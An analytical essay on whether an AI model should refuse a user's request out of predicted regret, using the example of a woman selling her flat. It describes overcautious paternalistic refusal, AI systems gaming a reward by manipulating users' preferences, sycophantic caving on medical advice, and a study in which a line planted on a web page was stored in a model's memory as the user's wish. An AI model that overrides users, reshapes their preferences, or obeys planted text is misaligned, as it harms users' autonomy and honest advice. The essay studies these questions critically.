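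The result supports refusing the sale less than it first seems to. The person's preferences never change in this model, so a robot that disobeys her is only correcting how she pursues what she wants. The model also treats her errors as random slips, which become very rare when a lot is at stake. With β still at 2, she would pick the worse of two options less than 1% of the time if their values differed by 10. By that formula, the assistant has more reason to question her coffee order than the sale of her home. But people can be badly wrong about large matters, such as house prices, and Milli and colleagues accept that their formula doesn't accurately describe human behaviour. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

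### What people would want if they knew more

A more ambitious proposal is to go by the preferences someone would have if she were wiser, rather than those she has now. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and simply hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't really help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B.

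Yudkowsky describes the problem partly in terms of predicted regret. If Fred gets box A, he will wish he had chosen box B, and if he gets box B, he will be satisfied. This works well for Fred because he wants a diamond both before and after he opens the box, so nobody has to choose between his earlier and later wishes. The woman with the flat is like Fred if she has overlooked how hard it will be to get another mortgage, but much less like him if she will simply come to care more about having a home.

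Extrapolating someone's volition means asking what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wishes she were. Yudkowsky suggests three ways in which the answer can be less than solid:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the answer to her. If she would agree as soon as she saw the mortgage rules, the distance is short. If she would agree only after years of argument about what makes a good life, it is much longer.
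- *Spread* is how unpredictable the answer is. She might come to prefer a settled life if she fell in love next spring, but not otherwise.
- *Muddle* is how far she contradicts herself, as she would if she were going to complain whether or not she sold.

An accurate forecast reduces none of these by itself. It may only tell her precisely how large the spread is.

Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, nobody should extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view should prevail, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. Under this rule, the assistant would have to sell the flat, because the woman has heard the forecast and repeated her request.

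But he doesn't apply the rule to a genie. If Fred tells the genie to stop warning him and grant a wish that will kill him, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting him. A very powerful AI system may be closer to a genie than to a friend. In the model's terms, the fatal wish has an enormous *R*, which explains why someone might refuse it. The flat is a much less serious case, and Yudkowsky doesn't say where the rule for friends stops and the rule for genies begins.

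Yudkowsky's proposal was about what a superintelligence should do for humankind, not about individual requests. The superintelligence would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed, and it would be more willing to prevent things than to cause them. Yudkowsky would give our distant future selves a good deal of power to warn us off things we are bound to regret, but he would demand much more before letting them direct us towards something we can't understand.

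That seems to favour refusing, which only stops something, but stopping someone from changing her life means she goes on living as she does. If nobody else can sell the flat, refusing to sell it amounts to making her stay at home for another year.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea on a reference site about AI, warns that it is far too difficult to be a good goal for the first advanced AI. It also describes what an AI should do when people's extrapolated wishes don't agree. The AI should save people from destruction, which nearly everyone wants, but it shouldn't interfere with their pizza toppings. Even if an AI correctly predicted that a vegetarian would enjoy the taste of pepperoni most, giving it to her wouldn't be helpful, and she would have good reason to object.

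Acting on extrapolated volition is difficult mainly because somebody has to decide how to extrapolate. Arbital concedes that even a phrase like "know more" seems value-laden. Suppose the woman would keep her flat if she first heard from lonely travellers and then from people who had always wished they had travelled, but would sell it if she heard from them in the opposite order. Whoever chose the order would then determine whether she sold. Yudkowsky himself advises that an AI should not guess when spread and muddle are too great, as they probably would be for many questions about how to live.

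The result is also very hard for the person to challenge, like a claim about what her ideal self would want. Yudkowsky tells us not to believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. A company that has its own reasons for refusing a request deserves the same suspicion.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

So far the assistant has only reported *p*, which is a fact about the woman. But an assistant that talks to her every day can also change *p*.

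In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant's training rewards only her future satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health and encourage her to eat whatever she likes. She ends up truly satisfied, though the prospect might once have horrified her.

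A second example shows this with numbers. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, and each later one is worth 100 by his new preferences. A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it predicts at least three rounds of interaction.

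Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences a system should serve:

| Preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | It can pay to change her into someone easier to please |
| Those she ends up with | Any influence counts as a success if it leaves her content |
| Those she started with | The system can hold her to them, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
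| Those she would have developed without the system | The system can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
| Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be unable to do anything useful |
| Only those of the next moment | It can still pay to influence her, as clickbait does |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it may lead her away from it |
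| All of them, each of which must approve at least as much as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

Extrapolated volition is an example of the rule that serves one privileged set of preferences. An assistant that refuses a request because it predicts regret comes closest to serving the preferences the customer ends up with. If the company rewards the assistant when customers are glad of a refusal a year later, it can earn the reward by refusing the right people, or by refusing the wrong people and spending the year teaching them to be glad. The brainwashing objection to later consent relied on a mad scientist, but ordinary training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

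The rule that every set of preferences must approve, which looks like the safest, can give a person's later self a veto that her present self lacks. In the earlier example of the flat, her present self scored selling at 10 and keeping at 4, while her later self scored selling at 2 and keeping at 7. Her later self would object to a sale, so the assistant must do nothing. If another agent will sell the flat anyway, the decision is still hers. If no one else can sell it, she has to keep it, though her present self would rather sell.

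These examples are simple and invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often. However, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has complete information about the preferences a person could come to have and how its actions would change them. Even then, they find no rule that avoids both bad influence and excessive caution. This is further reason to think that better prediction alone won't settle when to refuse.

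People may also change their behaviour just because they think an AI has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, report four experiments with 1,305 people, based on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In the first two experiments, each participant could take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The prediction had fixed the contents before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

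When participants thought an AI had made a prediction, 41% took only the second box in the first experiment and 42–45% did in the second. When they thought a random device had decided what was in that box, 26% and about 15% did. No AI was actually making predictions, and nobody told participants how accurate it was supposed to be, but in the second experiment they estimated on average that it was right about 62% of the time. In a later experiment with imagined situations, a human expert's predictions had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's, so people don't show this deference only to machines.

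In the last experiment, participants chose five times and saw the result after each round. For some of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and more and more of them did. Across all participants, prediction accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, though the prediction method never changed. This must be partly because people who kept finding the second box empty had good reason to take the dollar as well. But after repeated failures of prediction, 30.6% still left the dollar behind in the final round.

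This is only indirect evidence about regret, because the money in the box depended on the prediction and the value of a year in Lisbon doesn't. But the experiments suggest that many people will treat an AI as an authority on themselves without evidence that it is one. If the woman does this, she might drop her plan because she thinks the matter is settled. Or she might sell, have a bad week in April and take it for the start of the regret she was expecting. Naito and Shirado tested neither possibility. A company that counted such cases as successful forecasts would be partly measuring its own influence.

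An assistant can also argue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade 6,923 others in text conversations. Elite debaters, who had prepared and could win large bonuses, moved people's views on British policy 8.3 points out of 100 more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved them a further 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21p out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7p.

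The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the best debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. An assistant could give the woman many stories about unhappy sellers, and she might not notice which were misleading.

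These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, still larger than that of human persuaders. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue, and most people know more about their own lives than about government policy. One conversation would probably not keep the woman content with a refusal for two years. But participants had only one short conversation about each issue, while an assistant that handles her correspondence can return to the subject every day.

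In the model, the assistant can therefore influence *A* as well as *p*. It can raise *p*, the chance that she will regret selling, by frightening her about it, and it can lower *A* by talking her into not minding a refusal. A high *p* and a low *A* would then seem to justify refusing, even though the assistant had produced both. A fair test of its forecasts would keep them secret from the sellers and have something other than the assistant talk to them in the meantime.

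### Depending on a benevolent superior

Suppose the assistant never tries to influence her, forecasts perfectly, and refuses only when refusing would do her more good than harm. The philosopher Robert Sparrow would still object. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he argues that we would be no freer under a superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare than pets are under a kind owner.

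Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that you are unfree if someone has the power to stop you at will, even if they don't use it. A dog whose owner lets it run all over the house is unfree in this sense, because it runs only with the owner's permission. Pettit says that one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them.

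This adds a harm that the model leaves out. *A* applies only to the people the assistant refuses, but domination affects everyone who depends on it. If a thousand people need a system's permission to sell their homes and it refuses one of them, the other 999 have still sold only because it let them. They may also start to pander to the system, as Sparrow expects people to do with a powerful AI and as employees do with an unpredictable boss. The woman might learn to call her trip a career break because the assistant seems to approve of those.

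Sparrow considers several replies. One is that a friendly AI would interfere only for our good, but so might a benevolent dictator. Another is that it could listen to us first, which he thinks helps only if we can also stop it when its reasons don't convince us. He has most trouble with the reply that designers might guarantee that the AI would never want to act against us. He admits that this pushes republican ideas to their limits, but insists that we would still be at its mercy, since it could harm us if it wanted to. In his view, only an AI unable to act against us would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence.

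The best reply accepts Pettit's standard, that interference isn't arbitrary if the people affected can effectively contest it, but distinguishes predicting people from having power over them. An assistant might know exactly what the woman will regret and still have to sell the flat once she has heard the forecast and confirmed her request. It would predict her life far better than she can without being her master. Sparrow reaches his conclusion by assuming, as many writers on superintelligence do, that a sufficiently intelligent AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power. A system doesn't need that ability to forecast regret well.

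This defends prediction but not refusal, because a refusal she can't contest is the sort of power that worries Pettit. The company might answer that its refusals aren't arbitrary, since they follow her own judgement two years from now. But she can't challenge that evidence, because she hasn't formed that judgement yet and only the assistant claims to know what it will be.

One could also reply that other things matter besides freedom. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, and a system that cured every disease might be worth depending on. Its cures would give us a reason to tolerate its power to refuse us, but they wouldn't justify refusing someone's request about their own flat.

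### One assistant among many, or the only one

Both the loss of freedom and the good that a refusal can do depend on whether anyone else will sell the flat. The model so far assumes that a refusal always prevents the sale. Let *s* be the chance that it does. The assistant then has reason to refuse only if

s[pR − (1 − p)D] > A.

With *R* at 10 and *D* at 6 as before, the most that overruling her can cost if the refusal is to be worthwhile is:

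| | Forecast of 80% | Certain forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant among many (*s* = 0.1) | 0.68 | 1 |
| The only system that can sell the flat (*s* = 1) | 6.8 | 10 |

When she can easily go elsewhere, *A* is low, but she will probably sell anyway, so even with a perfect forecast, refusing isn't worthwhile if *A* is 1 or more. When only one system can sell the flat, refusing works, but it also takes the decision away from her completely, and *A* may be 9 or more. Most of the conditions that make a refusal effective also raise *A*. Refusing is easiest to justify when it reliably prevents something terrible, as with the thousand-year lock, because *R* is then large enough to outweigh almost any *A*.

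Having many assistants also limits the damage from a mistaken model. If one assistant's model of what people care about omits promises to dying sisters, another's may include them. Some customers will sell through an assistant that doesn't refuse, and people can learn from their later lives whether the other assistants were right to refuse. These benefits disappear if all the assistants use the same forecasting model, like the ten competitors described earlier that would all give her the same answer. With a single system, the same mistake would affect everyone who wanted to do the same unusual thing, and there might be nobody left whose experience could correct it.

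A common system would give great power to whoever controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about persuasion, arguing that even if everyone had equal access to the best AI, its developers could tilt the outcome by choosing which positions it would argue for. The developers of a system that everyone needed could likewise decide how much a year of travel is worth compared with a secure home. They would choose *R*, *D* and *A* for millions of people, most of whom would never see the numbers.

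Refusals by such a system would be more like laws than like a shop refusing to serve someone. Pettit thinks that public power is compatible with freedom only when people can challenge it through public discussion, and a forecast about one person is hard to discuss publicly. A general rule treats people alike, so it will sometimes give the wrong result where a perfect forecaster would not, but people can understand it beforehand and campaign to change it. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that a superintelligence looking after the world should keep to a small set of background rules that people can learn, and not try to optimise every detail of their lives. A ban on locking yourself into an experience for a thousand years could be such a rule, but a ban on selling your home if the system gives you more than an 80% chance of regret could not, because you would have no way of knowing whether it applied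 to you until the system told you.

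## Warnings, delays and advance commitments instead of refusal

The last premise of the argument for refusing is that nothing less intrusive would work. That depends on the aim. Refusing will nearly always prevent the most regretted sales, because some women will hear a warning and sell anyway. But if the aim is for the woman to make her own decision knowing the forecast, a warning that she understands and rejects has succeeded. An assistant that treats her sale as proof that the warning failed is assuming it has a right to decide the outcome, which is premise 3 and needs its own argument.

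A warning fails if the person doesn't take it in, or if she does but can't act on it, like someone who knows at noon that she will give in at midnight. More intrusive responses are worth considering mainly when one of these failures is likely.

### Telling her the forecast

The assistant can tell the woman that 80% of sellers like her regret it, explain what they regret, and sell the flat if she still wants to. This takes a few minutes and leaves the decision with her. If most of the regretful sellers couldn't get another mortgage, she can ring a bank to check whether she could before she lists the flat. To be fair to her plan, the assistant should also tell her how many people regret staying, or admit that it doesn't know.

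In 2024, Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials of decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out a patient's options and the chances of each outcome. Patients who used them knew more and judged the risks more accurately, but later regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did. Like these aids, a warning can be useful without preventing regret, because an informed person can still be unlucky or come to care about different things.

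A percentage is also hard to picture. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues tried to make the future more vivid. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each undecided between two options, such as law school and medical school. Most talked for at least seven minutes with one or more simulated versions of themselves thirty years older. Each version had an aged face, a copy of the participant's voice, and memories written by a language model. A control group just thought about the decision until they felt ready to go on.

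| Future selves they met | What the researchers counted | Met future selves | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who had chosen option A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| One who had chosen option B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| One for each option | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| One for each option, plus one who had chosen something new | Chose the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The effects of meeting a single future self fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The other two passed it, but the groups were small. The 20% who chose the new option were eight of 40 people, compared with one of 37 in the control group.

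The new option is the most encouraging result for an assistant designed to help without refusing. For the woman, that option might be letting the flat and using the rent to travel, which she may not have considered. A refusal would leave her with the two options she started with.

But Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked people what they had decided straight after the conversations, so we don't know whether those who changed their minds chose better. Their sense of conflict and of being in control improved no more than the control group's. The language model also gave every future self a life that had turned out well. An assistant that showed the woman only a miserable version of herself who had sold would be doing something the study didn't test, and it would be closer to advertising than to informing her.

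A warning can turn into pressure. Some people treat an AI's prediction as certain, and an assistant that repeats it every day may frighten them out of a plan that suits them. It is probably safest to give the forecast once, with reasons, and repeat it only if something changes.

### Asking a question

By asking questions, the assistant can find out what its forecast left out. If it asks the woman why she wants to go this year, she may mention the promise to her dying sister. It could also ask what she would do if she wanted to come home in April. Her answer would tell the assistant something about her, and if she has none, she would learn that she hasn't planned for it.

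Some designers want assistants to work out people's motives without asking. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, give the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework even though she wants to learn the subject. They built an agent that watched 12 people use their computers for at least four days, inferred their motives and proposed things it could do for them. Across 140 ratings, people judged these proposals better at meeting their underlying needs than proposals made without the inferences, and just as useful in the short term.

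In a separate test on a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave the inferences 1.17 for depth and 1.30 for accuracy. An existing method scored −0.37 for depth but 1.72 for accuracy. The inferences seem good enough for an assistant to ask someone whether it has understood her, but not for it to override her request. Twelve people is also a small sample, and none of them was selling a home.

Questions are no longer a mild response when the answers decide whether the assistant helps, as when the woman must give a reason that satisfies it before it will list the flat. Asking "Are you sure?" five times is not much better, because the repetition also obstructs her.

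### A trial she can reverse

The assistant could suggest that she rent out the flat for three months and travel before deciding whether to sell. By the end she would know how she felt about being away, which neither she nor the assistant could know beforehand. A trial like this is especially useful for experiences that Paul thinks nobody can value in advance.

A trial can still mislead her. Three months away with a home to return to is different from a year without one, and the rent may not pay for the trip she wants. Some choices have no reversible form. For example, a woman who is already certain she never wants children would learn nothing from trying a coil before sterilisation.

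Gilbert and Ebert's experiments suggest that being able to reverse a decision may also make people less happy with it. If the woman knows she can return to the flat whenever she likes, she may spend the trip wondering whether she should. She may think being able to return is worth that worry, and the assistant can leave the choice to her. If it will sell only after a trial, the trial is no longer an option but a delay it imposes on her.

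### Making her wait

A compulsory delay is a small override, since she wants the sale now. A soft paternalist might defend it as a way to find out whether her decision is settled. It should help most when someone makes a request in a temporary state, such as rage or drunkenness, and could do something drastic before it passes.

Waiting periods for handguns delay a purchase without refusing it. In 2017, Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared American states before and after they changed their laws on handgun purchases. They estimated that making buyers wait a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7–11%. The suicide figure is the relevant one here, because preventing a murder isn't paternalism. States did not change their laws at random, so something else may explain part of the difference.

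Delays do less for people who have already thought the matter over. In 2016, Sarah Roberts and colleagues reported on women in Utah, where the law required them to wait 72 hours between an information visit and an abortion. Of the 309 women who answered a follow-up survey three weeks later, 86% had had the abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. Every woman had to wait, so nobody can tell how many of the 8% would have changed their minds without the wait. The wait averaged eight days instead of three because women had to arrange a second appointment.

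A short delay can amount to a refusal. Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, generally pays for sterilisation only if the patient signed a consent form at least 30 days earlier. A woman who wants the operation straight after giving birth, but signed too late, has to go home without it and find a way to come back. This is one reason many American women who ask for sterilisation after childbirth don't get it.

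The harm done by making a woman wait to sell her flat depends mainly on what she would lose by waiting. Suppose that preventing one regretted sale does 10 units of good, and that a fortnight's wait does 0.2 units of harm to each of a hundred women. The wait then does more good than harm if it prevents more than two regretted sales and no good ones. But if a woman's buyer will withdraw on Friday, the wait harms her about as much as a refusal would.

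An assistant can often avoid this problem because selling a home already takes weeks. It could list the flat today and ask her again just before she signs a binding contract, which would give her time to reconsider without delaying the sale.

### Holding her to an earlier choice

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. When he begs, they go against what he wants at that moment. But he chose the aim, foresaw the plea and told them how to respond, so they aren't putting their own judgement in place of his.

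An advance commitment differs from an override because the person has asked to be restrained. Ulysses ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast even if he begged to be released. An assistant that refuses a sale because it predicts the buyer will be bored or regret it has no such instructions. Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires interference without consent, and the crew have Ulysses's consent as long as his earlier order still counts. The case is hard because he tries to withdraw that consent when he asks to be released.

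Many people want to limit their own future choices. In 2006, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin published a field experiment with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 customers an account that locked their money away until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so the lock was its only attraction. Of these customers, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account, including those who declined it, than in a control group. Women who were impatient about immediate rewards but patient about distant ones were especially likely to sign up.

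The experiment shows that voluntary commitment can change what people do, though higher savings don't prove that people were glad they had saved. It also shows why customers should make the choice themselves. If the bank had locked everyone's savings, it would have imposed the restriction on the 72% of customers who turned it down.

This still leaves open what to do when the person objects. The clearest examples come from psychiatry, where a woman with bipolar disorder may write an advance directive while she is well, asking doctors to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses. Dutch law allows such directives. In a 2021 analysis by Tania Gergel and colleagues, 82% of 565 survey respondents with bipolar disorder supported the idea. Most of the supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking.

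Feinberg's rule of following the most voluntary decision supports the directive, because she was well when she wrote it and is manic when she refuses. The rule also supports Ulysses's original order, because the song causes his pleading. The evidence that directives help is promising but indirect. In a French trial of 394 people with serious mental illness, reported by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues in 2022, trained peer workers helped half the participants write directives. Over the next year, hospitals admitted 27% of that half against their will, compared with 40% of the others. But these directives mostly recorded the patients' wishes about their care, so the trial supports asking people in advance what they want but didn't test holding them to it while they protest.

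Commitments are harder to enforce against someone who is well. Suppose the woman tells the assistant in January not to sell her flat before June, whatever she says in the meantime, because she makes rash decisions in winter. After a miserable day in February, she demands at midnight that it list the flat. She predicted this request, so the assistant should hold her to her earlier instruction.

In March, an employer in Lisbon offers her a permanent job. She thinks about it for a week and calmly asks the assistant to sell. Both decisions are voluntary, and on Feinberg's suggestion the earlier one might take priority. That seems wrong, because she now knows something she didn't know in January and, as Davies says of former selves, the woman who gave the instruction no longer has anything at stake.

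The woman in January foresaw her objection, but that isn't enough either. Parfit's nobleman also foresaw his, very precisely, but he predicted a change of mind, while she predicted a lapse. If there were no peasants to consider, he would be asking his wife to impose a young man's ideals on a calm, well-informed middle-aged man for the rest of his life.

An assistant can't always tell a lapse from a change of mind, but the commitment can include a way to find out. The woman could agree in January that she can cancel it at any time with a week's notice. If she wants to cancel because of a bad evening, that will pass before the week is up, but if the reason is the job in Lisbon, it will still matter to her. The right notice period depends on the problem. A week would give little protection against a manic episode, which can last for months. An end date also limits the damage if the commitment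 is a mistake. The lock on the thousand years of string quartet was so dangerous because it had neither a way out nor an early end date.

A good forecaster could help people make commitments like these. It might notice that the woman's rash requests nearly always come after midnight, and ask whether she wants it to hold them until morning. It would still need her agreement, because delaying her requests without it would be overriding her.

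### What developers tell their assistants

Two large AI developers have published rules that bear on this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, lists among its considerations "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If Claude disagrees with how someone wants code fixed, it may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it their way. By the same reasoning, Claude would presumably tell the woman about the forecast and then help her sell.

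Anthropic also wants Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", and not only to the user's immediate interests. It wants Claude to do this without being paternalistic, and it describes various forms of paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. It also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to asking what an ideal self would want. Claude could misuse that test to justify a refusal, but in its examples Anthropic mostly uses the test to limit flattery and unhealthy dependence.

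OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has some rules that nobody can change and a larger set of defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the fixed rules are mostly prohibitions aimed at things like catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and illegality, a list that doesn't include later regret. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first insists on an ethical justification.

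OpenAI's general reason for this is that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a huge scale. It also tells models acting on a user's behalf to minimise irreversible actions and favour reversible ones, while still completing the task. That would support suggesting that she let the property before selling it, but not refusing to sell once she had considered the suggestion.

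Both companies describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the rules, and Anthropic expects its document to change.

### Training assistants for well-being

Other researchers think assistants currently defer too much. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies train language models on the answers people prefer in the moment, and so produce assistants that flatter users. They want every provider to offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being, with reduced regret as one possible measure of success.

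One proposed answer to the charge of paternalism is to make the mode optional and give users control over it. A user could choose a "concierge" that does what she asks, a "collaborator" that thinks with her or a "coach" that challenges her. The assistant would have to state its objectives and justify any pushback, and the user could overrule it. The woman's coach might argue with her about selling the flat, but it would still sell it if she insisted.

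This is a good answer about refusals but a less convincing one about training. Anderson and colleagues compare the assistant they want to a mentor, a therapist and a parent who won't hand over sweets on demand. A parent can decide for a child, while a mentor can only advise, and a company could drift from advising users to deciding for them while measuring the same outcomes. Rewarding an assistant for reducing regret also brings back the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe, since the assistant can earn the reward by teaching people to be content. If the company asks only people who acted whether they have regrets, the assistant may also learn to discourage action.

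Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI safety research has concentrated on preventing harm and should also develop systems that help people flourish. They acknowledge that such systems could push users towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. As a safeguard, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her act on her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals for her.

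Guidance of this kind, which the user consents to beforehand, is a sort of advance commitment, so it raises the same question about what happens when the user objects. Laukkonen and colleagues want people to keep the power to choose what their systems aim at, which suggests that the woman could withdraw her consent. But they want communities to have that power too. If her community chose an assistant that favored settled homes over travel, the guidance might be imposed on her without her consent.

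### How assistants actually behave

Current assistants sometimes make people's decisions for them without predicting regret. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five language models on 100 everyday decisions. In 20 of these, such as whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children, the right choice depended on the user's priorities. When the assistant's memory contained only neutral facts about the user, it picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 0–3% of answers. When the user's preference for short, simple answers was added to the memory in a single line, the rate was 3–38%, depending on the model.

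A stranger could have a larger effect than the user. Cahyono had the models summarise a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants. Two of them always saved that line as the user's own wish for short answers without warnings and then chose for the user in 80% and 95% of later answers, while two other models never did.

The same stored preference also led models to leave out warnings. Answers left out something critical 4–16% of the time with neutral memory and 12–64% of the time with the preference for short answers. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. So if the woman once asked for brevity while planning a dinner, she might never hear that most sellers regret selling. When models had to list what the user must know before looking at her preferences, most of them restored much of the missing content and also chose for her less often. Language models wrote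 and graded the scenarios, and only one person reviewed them, so the exact rates are uncertain.

HumanAgencyBench, a broader test from 2025, measures six ways assistants can support users' control over their lives, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, who created it, found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. Newer models may behave differently.

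Assistants also make the opposite mistake and give way when they should hold to their advice. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) had models act as doctors or vets in 450 cases, advising people who were caring for a child, an animal or an older parent. In some conversations, the carer kept asking for a worse treatment. Among cases a model had handled well when asked neutrally, this pressure raised the share that ended in inappropriate care by 10 to 51 percentage points, beyond the decline seen in any long conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in 7% of cases in its first answer, 42% by its second and 70% by its fifth.

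Refusing a carer's request would usually not be paternalism, because the consequences would fall on someone else. But in 112 cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues found that a worse preference affected the models' responses about as much when the user was the patient's adult child as when the user was the patient.

These figures are harder to interpret when the patient herself asks. A competent patient may choose worse care, and Mishra and colleagues counted an answer as agreeing with her whether it recommended that care or merely permitted it. Permitting it respects her decision, but an assistant that starts recommending it because she has asked three times deprives her of honest advice. The woman selling her flat needs an assistant that can still believe she will probably regret it, tell her so if she asks, and carry out the sale anyway.

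### What users say they want

Few surveys ask people directly whether an assistant should refuse them for their own good. The closest broad evidence is *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), which analysed short instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. Some people wanted guardrails, meaning limits on what the AI will do or discuss, and others rejected them.

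All the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers who each wrote about 40 words on whatever came to mind. Nobody asked them about predicted regret. They also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. Still, an assistant that honestly reports its forecast does something close to what the largest group asked for, whereas refusing imposes the kind of limit that people disagree about.

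Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also noticed that people often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do only on request. The milder responses to the woman's plan can be divided the same way. An assistant could give a forecast or ask a question by default, and use waiting periods and locks only for people who have asked for them.
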